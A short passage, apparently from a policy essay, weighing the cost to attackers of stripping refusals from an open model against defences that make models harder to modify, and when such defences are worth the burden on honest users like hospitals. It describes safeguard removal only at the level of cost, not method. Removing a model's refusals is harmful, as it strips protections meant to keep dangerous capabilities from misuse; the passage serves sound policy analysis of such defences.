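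The cost to an attacker is often modest. Anthropic estimates that removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 would cost a practised team $1,200. A defence that made this 25 times as expensive would raise the cost only to $30,000, and only the first team would have to pay it. That would deter someone acting on impulse, but hardly a criminal group that expects to earn more than that from the model.

Making a model harder to modify therefore makes the most sense when the model offers a new and dangerous capability, when removing the protection even once takes substantial resources, and when someone will use the delay. The extra work must also be manageable for honest users. Once one unlocked copy is circulating, attackers no longer need to remove the protection themselves, but a hospital that keeps using the official version still faces the extra work each time it retrains the model.
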